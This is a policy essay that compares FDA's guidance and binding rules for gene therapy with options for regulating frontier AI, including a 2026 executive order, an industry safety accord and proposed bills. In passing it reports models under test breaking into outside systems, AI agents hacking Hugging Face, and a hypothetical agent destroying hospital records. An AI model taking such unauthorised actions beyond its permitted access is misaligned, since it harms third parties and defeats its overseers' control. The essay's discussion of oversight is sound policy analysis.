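# Revisable non-binding guidance or binding rules for frontier AI: what gene therapy regulation shows

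## Guidance, binding rules, and who oversees gene therapy and frontier AI

Binding rules and guidance are the two main written tools governments use to oversee a new technology. A binding rule is a requirement in a statute or regulation, and anyone who breaks it can be punished. Guidance is an agency's published recommendations, which legally bind neither the agency nor the public. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines and can stop human trials. Since the 1980s it has used both tools to oversee biological medicines, such as vaccines and antibodies, and gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells. FDA left much of the technical detail to guidance so that it could revise the detail as the science changed.

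People who work on AI policy now disagree about whether governments should handle safety at the leading AI developers in a similar way. The biologics record is relevant, but FDA never used guidance alone, and the record is easy to misread without knowing what the guidance was attached to.

### One safety test, from statute to guidance

A company that wants to treat a liver disease by using a modified virus to carry a gene into the patient has to deal with a statute, a regulation and a guidance document, in descending order of authority.

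Congress passes the statute, which appears in the United States Code as *Regulation of biological products* (2021). It bars anyone from putting a biological product on the interstate market without a licence, which the government grants only if the applicant shows that the product is "safe, pure, and potent" and that the factory meets set standards. Violators risk a fine of up to $500, a year in prison, or both. The text is old and contains little technical detail. Its definition of a biological product still includes arsphenamine, a syphilis drug from 1910, but doesn't mention gene therapy, which FDA regulates under the same definition. The statute also requires the health secretary to set the conditions under which a product still under study can go without a licence.

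Those requirements are a regulation, which an agency writes under a power granted by Congress and which has the force of law. They make up the part of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Investigational New Drug Application*. The application of that name, the IND, must be in effect before anyone tests an unlicensed medicine in people in the US. According to the Code's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), an IND takes effect 30 days after FDA receives it unless FDA objects, so the sponsor (the company or institution that takes responsibility for the trial) doesn't need signed permission.

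The IND must contain "adequate information" from animal or laboratory studies, on the basis of which the sponsor has concluded that the trial is reasonably safe. The regulation does not specify which animals to use, how many, or for how long. The tests vary with the trial, and the regulation adds only that FDA has guidance documents describing ways to meet the requirement.

FDA's *Preclinical Assessment of Investigational Cellular and Gene Therapy Products* (2013) is the relevant document for the company with the liver treatment. In it, FDA recommends that sponsors consider a biodistribution study before the first human trial if the virus belongs to a new class, or if they have significantly changed its formulation, its dose or the way it enters the body. In such a study, researchers give the product to animals and measure how many copies of the virus's genetic material have reached each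 tissue, including tissues it was never meant to reach and the cells that make eggs and sperm. A sponsor who skips the study should give a justification, but FDA defines "should" in the same document as a recommendation, not a requirement.

If the company skips the study, it has not broken the law. FDA's reviewers will read its reasons and may accept them. If they don't, they cannot penalise the company for departing from the guidance, but they can find under the regulation that the IND lacks enough information to assess the risk to patients. That finding is a ground for a clinical hold, an FDA order that stops a trial or prevents it from starting.

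The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) sets out how a hold works. FDA can order one by telephone, but must first try to settle the problem with the sponsor unless patients face immediate and serious risk. It must send the sponsor a written explanation within 30 days. If the trial has not begun, nobody may receive the drug. If it has, the sponsor may enrol no new patients and should take current patients off the drug unless FDA allows otherwise for their safety. The grounds for holding a first-stage trial include an unreasonable and significant risk of injury, unqualified investigators, and a misleading investigator brochure. The trial may resume only when FDA notifies the sponsor. FDA can go further and terminate the IND, for example when a sponsor fails to report serious and unexpected side effects promptly. Unless FDA orders a hold, its comments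 to a sponsor about deficiencies in an IND are "solely advisory".

Binding rules for gene therapy also have much of the flexibility that people credit to guidance. A sponsor can ask FDA to waive an IND requirement, and in an emergency it can ask by telephone. FDA may agree if the waiver would not expose patients to a significant and unreasonable risk and if, for example, the sponsor's alternative would satisfy the requirement.

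### How FDA writes a regulation and how it writes guidance

FDA makes regulations through "notice and comment". It publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, and anyone may comment, typically for 60 days, according to FDA's guide for commenters. The agency then considers the comments and publishes a final rule.

The regulation that governs FDA guidance went through these steps itself. FDA first set out its procedures for guidance in a guidance document, completed in February 1997 after a public meeting the year before. Congress then added provisions on guidance to the food and drug statute. According to FDA's February 2000 proposal and September 2000 final rule, the agency proposed a regulation on February 14, 2000, took comments until May 1, and published the final version on September 19. The procedural rule took effect a month later, about eight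 months after FDA proposed it.

The result is the section of the Code of Federal Regulations called *Good guidance practices* (2019). Through it FDA bound itself to a procedure for writing documents that bind nobody. The procedure depends on how much is at stake:

- "Level 1" guidance contains a first interpretation of a legal requirement, a more than minor change of policy, or complex or highly controversial science. FDA must announce a draft in the Federal Register, invite comment, review what comes in, and then issue the final version. It may skip the draft stage and take comments afterwards if it decides that prior participation is "not feasible or appropriate".
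- "Level 2" guidance covers existing practice and minor changes. FDA posts it, applies it at once, and takes comments afterwards.

Anyone may comment on any guidance at any time, or ask FDA to revise or withdraw it. FDA must periodically review its existing guidance. Drafters may not write "must", "shall" or "required" except to describe a duty already in a statute or regulation. FDA also may not first announce a new expectation to a broad audience in a speech or press interview.

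Every guidance document includes a statement that it is not binding. The statement in FDA's notice on *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that the guidance represents the agency's current thinking and that a company can use another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. FDA employees can also depart from guidance, but only with an appropriate justification and a supervisor's agreement. A company that thinks a reviewer is treating guidance as a requirement can complain to the reviewer's supervisor and, if that fails, up the chain to an ombudsman.

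Level 1 guidance and a regulation therefore follow much the same path until the final step, and guidance is not necessarily quick. The 2026 notice announced answers to common questions about cell and gene therapy, which FDA had issued in draft in November 2024 and finalized 21 months later. The agency described the changes as added resources, corrected typos and editorial edits. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA finalizes Q&A guidance on developing cell and gene therapies*, also found a substantive new line supporting alternatives to animal testing.

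A points to consider document is a type of guidance, mainly from the 1980s and 1990s, that lists what the developer of a new kind of biological product should think through and test. In its *Points to Consider in the Manufacture and Testing of Monoclonal Antibody Products* (1997), which replaced a version from three years earlier, FDA called such documents a flexible approach and particularly useful in a rapidly evolving field. The label later became less common, probably because FDA standardised the names of its guidance in 1997. FDA reissued its 1991 *Points to Consider in Human Somatic Cell Therapy and Gene Therapy* in 1998 as *Guidance for Human Somatic Cell Therapy and Gene Therapy*.

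### Gene therapy and its overseers

Gene transfer means putting genetic material into cells to change what they do. A vector, often a virus that can no longer reproduce, carries the material into the cells. Doctors either give the vector to the patient directly or treat cells outside the body and return them. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) uses "gene therapy" only for gene transfer that aims to benefit health. The dangers include an immune reaction to the vector, delivery to the wrong tissue, and damage to the patient's own genes that leads to cancer.

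The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, oversaw this research before FDA did. It created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974, when scientists were worried about the hazards of splicing DNA from different organisms. Two years later, NIH issued the NIH Guidelines, which set conditions for such research at the institutions it funds. FDA decided in 1984 that it would regulate gene therapy products, so for some years two federal bodies with quite different powers reviewed gene therapy trials, as did local boards.

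| Body | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Stop a trial with a clinical hold, terminate an IND, refuse a licence | Decide on ethical and social values |
| NIH | Withhold funds from those who broke the NIH Guidelines | Reach research at institutions it did not fund |
| RAC | Review trial protocols in public and, until the mid-1990s, approve them | Stop a trial by its own order once its role became advisory |
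| Local boards | Approve or refuse a study at their own institution | Set national policy |

Unlike FDA guidance, the NIH Guidelines were partly binding. Compliance is mandatory for research that NIH funds, as Finch and Gostin (2026) note in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. NIH had also shown that it would act against a researcher. In 1980 an American investigator carried out the first gene transfer experiments on people, in Italy and Israel, and according to the Institute of Medicine was later censured for misleading regulators and lost access to NIH funding. Losing that funding is a severe penalty for a university scientist, but the threat meant little to a company that paid for its own research at a site without NIH money. That gap is one reason FDA's powers mattered so much.

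The division of labour between RAC and FDA shifted over time. In 1985 a working group of RAC issued its own points to consider for gene therapy protocols, six years before FDA did. RAC approved its first human protocol in 1988. In 1995 the two agreed that FDA would take over the review of protocols and that they would jointly choose which ones deserved a public hearing. In 1997 NIH confirmed that RAC's role was only advisory. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene transfer trial. RAC continued after the crisis, but its workload shrank. It selected about a fifth of protocols for public review in the year before the Institute of Medicine's report, and about 1 percent after NIH narrowed the criteria in 2016. NIH stopped convening it for protocol review in 2019. A successor committee, which discussed new biotechnologies in general and reviewed no individual trials, met for the last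 time in September 2025. FDA and the local boards can still stop a trial, but the US no longer has standing public review at the national level.

### Frontier AI and who can make demands of its developers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change from year to year. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the companies that build them. A frontier safety framework is a developer's own document setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For instance, a developer might test whether a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and promise tighter security or a delayed release if it could. Lawyers call expectations without legal force, such as guidance, voluntary commitments and industry codes, soft law. Frontier safety frameworks also began as soft law, but they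 differ from FDA guidance because the company that has to follow a framework also writes it and can rewrite it.

As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with their developers. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state attorney general can seek penalties in court. A comparable New York law takes effect in January 2027. The European Commission has the strongest powers, under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and pursue fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever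 is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the market, which is the closest AI equivalent to a clinical hold. Neither the US nor the EU has an equivalent of the IND, a general requirement to submit a safety case to a regulator and wait before proceeding.

Governments could steer safety practice in frontier AI through guidance that they revise as knowledge grows, or through binding rules. Supporters of guidance argue that nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work, so an agency should publish its best current advice and keep revising it. Supporters of binding rules argue that developers competing commercially will drop any costly precaution that nobody can enforce. Others would leave the technical detail in guidance and add a backstop, a binding duty or power that gives developers a strong reason to follow the guidance, as the clinical hold does for FDA's list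 of tests.

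## The case for guidance that is revised often

NIH had no power to write regulations for recombinant DNA research and could only attach conditions to its grants. According to one history of RAC, this was an advantage because NIH could easily amend its Guidelines as scientists learned more about the hazards. If Congress or a regulator had written the fears of the early 1970s into law, the rules might have stayed in force long after most biologists had given up those fears.

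People who want guidance for frontier AI make the same argument about a field that moves faster. The NIH example supports only part of their argument. The Guidelines were easy to change, but a laboratory that depended on NIH grants had to follow them. The history of RAC is therefore evidence for frequent revision but not for optional compliance.

Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, and separately Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston and Adam Thierer in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), start from what they call the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than legislatures and agencies can. They expect much of the governance of new technology to rely on soft law, meaning guidance and standards that are not legally binding, whether or not anyone would have chosen it. They therefore want governments and companies to get better at using it. Mingyan Liu, writing in the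 Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, opposes relying on soft law permanently but grants that it is quick to draft and that companies that help write their own rules have less reason to fight them. A recent supporter, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the voluntary commitments that six AI companies made in September 2026 as in many ways a positive step, but notes that they leave other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

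### Why supporters prefer advice to rules

The pacing argument has three premises: today's best safety tests will soon look poor, a rule takes longer to change than the tests do, and an agency that writes guidance will use its freedom to update it. Few people who work on frontier AI dispute the first. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological advances, along with a lack of consensus, had "rendered obsolete" the principles and proposed laws in a report that the House's own AI task force had issued less than two years earlier. Johnson had a motive to say so, since Congress had passed none of the proposed laws, but if he is even partly right, a Congress that had passed them promptly would already be amending them.

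The premise about agencies seems weaker, because FDA spent 21 months on its answers about cell and gene therapy and edited them only lightly. Guidance can change quickly, but only if an agency has the staff and the will to keep rewriting it.

Developers have asked for the same freedom over their own safety practices. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies that promised to publish frontier safety frameworks said that their approaches might change with the science, and that they would explain any change publicly. The promise to explain matters because without it outsiders can't tell whether a company changed its approach because it learned something or because it was unwilling to follow through.

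Supporters also expect developers to be more candid with an adviser than with a regulator. The people who train a model know far more about it than any official does. If what an engineer shows a government tester can later support a fine, the company's lawyers will want the engineer to show as little as possible. A tester who can't punish anyone may get to see unfinished results and hear the engineer's doubts. This works only if companies withhold information because they fear penalties, rather than to protect trade secrets or avoid embarrassment.

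Gene therapy doesn't fit that claim well. FDA gets detailed animal data from sponsors because they can't start a trial without an IND, and the threat of a clinical hold has not stopped them from providing it. The best reply is probably that an agency can only require the information it knows to ask for, and in a young field nobody may yet know to ask about the worrying result. AI developers have volunteered some bad news. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside the test. But California's reporting law was already in force, so goodwill may not fully explain these disclosures.

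Guidance also permits alternatives to what the agency recommends, so a developer who invents a better test can use it at once, and the agency can add the test to the next version if it works. At FDA, however, a reviewer can reject the substitute. Without that reviewer, nobody outside the company would know whether the alternative is better or merely cheaper. Binding rules can allow this freedom too, since FDA can waive its requirements for an IND.

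The last argument is that an agency's mistakes waste less effort in guidance than in regulation. Suppose an agency chooses ten tests, and three turn out to be worthless. If a regulation requires the tests, every developer has to run all ten until the agency amends it. If guidance recommends them, developers who notice the problem can drop the three worthless tests sooner. The less the agency knows when it chooses the tests, the more effort this saves.

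But developers might instead drop the three most expensive tests, even if those are good ones. They would then still run the wasteful tests, and some of the protection would be lost. So supporters need to show both that agencies make mistakes and that developers depart from guidance mostly where it is wrong, rather than where it is expensive to follow. The argument is also weaker when guidance leaves out a test that matters. The agency can add the test quickly, but only after somebody notices the omission, and for the gravest risks that may not happen until the harm has occurred.

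### What the United States has now

The federal government's main arrangement for reviewing frontier models is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision rests on a classified set of tests of what models can do in cybersecurity.
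2. A developer with a model in progress may ask the government whether it will count.
3. If it will, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", organisations that get it early. The access comes with terms that protect the developer's secrets.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with an eye to strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

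No one grants or refuses permission at any point. The order also states that this part cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. That limits the officials who carry out the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

Supporters of soft law can find much to like in this approach. Trump's order sets no fixed threshold, such as an amount of computing power, so the NSA director can adjust the threshold as models improve without waiting for a new order. Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, two months after the signing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Few agencies finish a regulation in that time. The negotiators also kept the framework light. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, notes that an earlier draft of the order had a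 much longer review window.

Yet the framework lacks the openness that makes FDA guidance useful. Anyone can read an FDA draft, so a rival company or an academic can point out that a recommended test is useless. The NSA's tests are secret. The White House would not comment on whether it would publish the framework, and Semafor pointed out that companies left out of the briefing might struggle to decide whether to opt in. Some of the secrecy is justified, because a published test of hacking ability could help hackers and would let developers train their models to the test. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from suggesting better tests, and letting in better methods was supposed to be one of the attractions of guidance that is revised often.

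The order is also narrow, because the tests that trigger it concern cybersecurity. A dangerous ability in biology would not by itself bring a model under the order.

An agency that meant to revise its guidance constantly would need technical staff, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious place for them. The Trump administration created CAISI by restructuring the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as it shifted federal attention from AI safety toward AI security. The order does not mention CAISI. Officials have to consult the Commerce Department through the head of NIST, but the NSA director decides which models count.

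Some in the industry want CAISI to have a larger role. The day after Trump signed the order, a frontier developer published a plan to make a strengthened CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The developer wanted binding rules as well as guidance, since its plan would also turn California's law and two similar state laws into federal law and then override the states.

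### The September commitments

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a short statement on safety. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, although the White House now lists SpaceX in xAI's place. The statement appears in press reports under two names. Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI in general. The signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The two are evidently the same document, since reports under either name give the same date, signers and four "layers" of control.

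The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What the accord asks of each company | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
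| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also quotes a White House statement that calls the standards due in January "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own. However, the signers did agree to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices.

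The accord is therefore quite different from guidance in FDA's sense. As with frontier safety frameworks, the companies supply the contents, and the government adds only an occasion to sign and a schedule. The accord has the speed and flexibility that supporters of guidance value, but it offers little support for arguments that depend on an expert agency learning from many companies and passing on the lessons.

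### The company that declines

The obvious objection to non-binding guidance is that companies face no penalty for declining to follow it. The executive order allows a developer to withhold its model from the government, and the dates in the table are not binding either. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord and face no consequence under it. Duball found no announced means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the broadcaster NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

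Supporters of soft law answer that companies have other reasons to take part, beginning with their reputations. A developer that refuses a review its rivals accept will have to explain itself to journalists, recruits and investors. This only works if outsiders can find out what the company did, but the accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. In OpenAI's case, the embarrassment came only after its models had hacked outside systems. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the New York Times revealed on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

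Customers may be a stronger influence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", and a bank choosing a model has good reason to ask who has tested it. The executive order may also offer a commercial reward, because it directs officials to help federal agencies, rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered models where appropriate. However, customers mostly protect themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face's protection could not depend on what OpenAI's customers had demanded. OpenAI now faces a class action over the break-in under a California computer fraud statute. Supporters of guidance can fairly say that a company that ignores good practice still risks being sued, but the guidance then depends partly on a binding law for its effect.

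The remaining pressure on the companies to behave well is the threat that Congress will otherwise write something worse for them. The accord itself says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, instead announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu read this as a claim that the job was done.

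The threat of legislation has to be believable, and at the federal level it is weak for now because Trump opposes new laws and Congress is at an impasse. Developers worry more about state legislatures. The threat also weakens when it works, because if six companies hire auditors on time, legislators will feel less urgency about requiring auditors, and the companies will then have less reason to keep paying for them. Supporters who rely on the threat therefore need a legislature that stays ready to act even when there has been no recent scandal.

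## The case for binding rules

In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014), law professor Nathan Cortez argues that threats of regulation lose their force over time. He was responding to Tim Wu, another law professor, who had advised agencies facing a disruptive technology to delay formal rules and steer companies with "threats", including guidance documents and warning letters. Wu thought threats were more flexible and less likely to come too early or miss their target. Cortez replied that an agency that begins with threats may never adopt anything firmer. Weak expectations then become the norm, and it usually takes a tragedy or another massive failure to make the agency act again. His example is FDA's neglected policy on medical software. He prefers the record of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which began with threats about internet service but soon turned them into binding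 rules.

The FCC example is weaker now. The agency repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, and a federal appeals court struck down a revived version in 2025. Binding rules can be unstable too, at least when the two major political parties disagree about them.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, now argues for binding AI standards at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. His September 2026 article is titled *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. A month later, in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler 2026), he objected that the White House accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. But he doesn't want to copy FDA. In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Wheeler 2024), he called licensing impractical and anti-competitive, and asked instead for technical and behavioural standards enforced by a dedicated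 regulator.

People who want binding rules disagree about how strict the rules should be. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) look for a path between self-regulation and strict approval before release. A far stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Supporters of binding rules agree, though, that the government should set minimum standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a September letter asking Senate leaders for standards that are "mandatory, binding, and enforceable".

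### Why the careful firm loses

Without enforceable standards that apply to everyone, some companies will cut corners on safety and leave society to deal with the consequences. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* calls this a "race to the bottom". An example with invented numbers shows how it can happen even when two companies would both rather be careful.

Two developers, Alpha and Beta, each have a new model ready. Each must decide whether to run a safety test that costs $20 million and delays release.

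- If they release at the same time, each earns $100 million before the cost of the test. If only one tests, it arrives late and earns $60 million, while its rival earns $140 million.
- An untested model might cause an accident that frightens customers away from both firms. For each untested model, the expected loss is $15 million to Alpha and $15 million to Beta.

| Profit in millions of dollars (invented) | Beta tests | Beta skips the test |
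|---|---|---|
| **Alpha tests** | Alpha 80, Beta 80 | Alpha 25, Beta 125 |
| **Alpha skips the test** | Alpha 125, Beta 25 | Alpha 70, Beta 70 |

If Beta tests, Alpha earns $80 million by testing and $125 million by skipping. If Beta skips, Alpha earns $25 million by testing and $70 million by skipping. Either way, skipping pays Alpha $45 million more, because it brings in $40 million in extra sales and saves $20 million on the test, minus $15 million in expected damage to Alpha itself. Beta faces the same choice, so both skip and earn $70 million each, although each would have earned $80 million if both had tested.

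A penalty of more than $45 million would make testing the more profitable choice for Alpha. With a $50 million penalty, Alpha earns $80 million by testing and $75 million by skipping if Beta tests, or $25 million and $20 million if Beta skips. This assumes the regulator always catches a firm that skips. If it catches one in three, the penalty has to exceed $135 million. The AI Now Institute, a research group that brought together experts on FDA and on AI, concluded in a memo that penalties must go far beyond the current standard to matter to some of the world's biggest companies. The $500 fine in the biologics statute would not change Alpha's choice. FDA's real power is that a company can't sell a medicine without a licence. A rule that barred Alpha from selling an untested model would likewise remove the need to work out the right fine.

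The example also suggests when companies will welcome a rule. Suppose each untested model costs each firm only $5 million in expected losses, instead of $15 million. Each firm then earns $90 million if both skip testing and $80 million if both test, so they would presumably lobby against a testing requirement. Some large developers do ask for regulation. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, where many of the developers are based, welcomed this in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He argued that only legislation can extend a requirement for independent monitors to every company.

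Real competition is less bleak than the table in some ways, because Alpha and Beta will compete again with their next models and customers may pay more for a tested model. The example also assumes the test works. If the test finds nothing useful, the penalty costs each firm $20 million and makes nobody safer.

### Harm to people who never agreed to it

The table covers only the two firms. Suppose each untested model also causes an expected $100 million of harm to people unconnected to either firm, such as hospital patients whose records an AI agent destroys. Neither firm has a commercial reason to count that harm, and the patients had no say in the decision to skip the test.

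The person who bears most of the risk in a gene therapy trial has to consent, but AI developers can't ask everyone who might suffer from an accident. Supporters of binding rules think approval by an elected legislature is the nearest substitute for that consent, and a better one than approval by a committee of the company's own board. People live with other risks they never agreed to, such as those from lorries and chemical plants, but under laws that their representatives can change.

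Another solution would be to make developers pay for the harm. If Alpha had to pay the $100 million, its $45 million gain from skipping the test would become a $55 million loss, and it would run the test even without a rule requiring it. However, the AI Now memo warns that proving who caused an AI harm is a significant barrier in court. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so liability deters the largest potential harms least.

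The risk of irreversible harm is another argument for binding rules. Regulators often learn from accidents, which is tolerable when the first accident is small enough to recover from. A gene therapy trial treats a limited number of patients, and FDA can stop it after the first death. That death is permanent, but the harm doesn't usually spread to people outside the trial. An engineered virus could spread, and so could a model whose files people have copied onto thousands of computers, because no regulator can recall all the copies. If a regulator has to see such a harm before it knows which rule to write, it will write the rule too late. Cortez observes that agencies tend to wait for a tragedy, and that tendency is much more worrying here than in medical software.

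Irreversibility is a reason to act before there is proof of harm, but it doesn't settle which rule to adopt or how strict to make it.

Delay can also do permanent harm, since patients can die waiting for a useful medicine. Supporters of early rules answer that a legislature can undo a needless rule but not a catastrophe. This assumes that legislatures actually repeal needless rules.

### Equal treatment and a day in court

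A regulation binds every company it covers to the same published text. A company that thinks the agency had no power to make the rule, or no good reason for it, can ask a judge to strike it down. Guidance is harder to challenge, because the agency can reply that it has not required anything. Companies may still follow it for fear of annoying the regulator, and then they bear the burden of a rule without the right to contest it.

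This may already be happening in AI. Trump's executive order disclaims mandatory licensing, yet Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a licensing bill now in the Senate would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, developers already need something close to permission, and the government decides which models to review with classified tests. A statute could at least make the criteria public and provide an appeal, although a company can also sue merely to postpone a rule it dislikes.

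### Approval regulation and its fit with AI

Under approval regulation, a company may not release a product until a regulator agrees. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it more exactly as regulation in which the regulator requires tests before a company takes a further step, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. A licence that anyone can get by paying a fee doesn't qualify, because it involves no testing. A duty to report test results doesn't qualify either, because the regulator has no veto.

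The regulator's veto changes what companies do long before the regulator uses it. A company expects the regulator to be harder to convince than its own managers, so it tests more than it otherwise would. It also wants to keep the regulator's trust because it has other products on the way, and the newest medicines tend to earn the most. The AI Now memo calls approval before sale potentially the most powerful point at which to intervene, and finds that FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a product is on the market. The memo also credits FDA's demands with making drug companies investigate how their products work.

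Even so, the memo calls "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It finds FDA's methods easier to apply to a particular use of AI, such as a diagnostic tool, than to the general-purpose model on which that use is built.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of FDA's power over medicines, has similar doubts. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a simple copy of the FDA system would fit frontier AI badly, for these reasons among others:

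- **The product is hard to define.** FDA approves a particular molecule. A developer may keep changing a model after release, customers connect it to other software, and anyone with the skills can alter a model whose files are public. The regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product.
- **The harms are deeply uncertain.** FDA reviewers know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have established ways to measure the risk. For frontier AI, nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong, let alone the odds. Carpenter suggests that imagining scenarios may matter at least as much as estimating probabilities.
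- **Production is hard to observe.** Drug trials involve hospitals, outside statisticians and registration with FDA, and insurers rarely pay for unapproved medicines. A developer can train and test a model on its own computers with few outsiders watching.

The observation problem seems the least serious at the frontier for now, because Carpenter expects approval to work better with fewer producers and only a few companies build the most capable models. A statute could also list the changes that require a new review. Uncertainty about harm is the hardest of these problems, since a regulator that doesn't know what to look for has little basis for approving or refusing a model. It would have just as much trouble writing good guidance, although bad advice usually does less harm than a mistaken refusal.

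Binding rules would also have to set when a regulator can stop a model. FDA can stop a therapy before the first human trial, through the IND, and again before sale. Models under test have already broken into outside systems, so a check only at release would have come too late. Carpenter's analysis is compatible with an earlier check, and he doesn't reject approval regulation outright. He suggests that governments could try parts of it without building a whole FDA, and that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules elsewhere.

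### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

As of December 5, 2026, Congress has passed neither of the two strictest serious proposals. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model and would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system.

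The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November. It would mandate safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues describe stronger measures in the draft that followed:

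- Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies release them or use them internally.
- Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
- CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.
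- Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

Testing before internal use would require a check earlier than MONITOR does, closer to FDA's control over the first human trial. But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress had passed it the week the draft appeared, the main requirements would have started in June 2028. Only the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

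Neither proposal would override stronger state laws. Nor would the revised FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal safety standards but would let the government block dangerous models. This is a quick change from an earlier draft by the bill's sponsors, which would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators were still planning an override in September, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

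*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Schiff will almost certainly have to introduce MONITOR again.

### The risk of fixing the wrong test in law

Wu's worry about premature rules applies to frontier AI. A poor test is even harder to drop from a statute than from a regulation, because only Congress can amend a statute. Developers may also stop looking for a better test, since it wouldn't count toward compliance.

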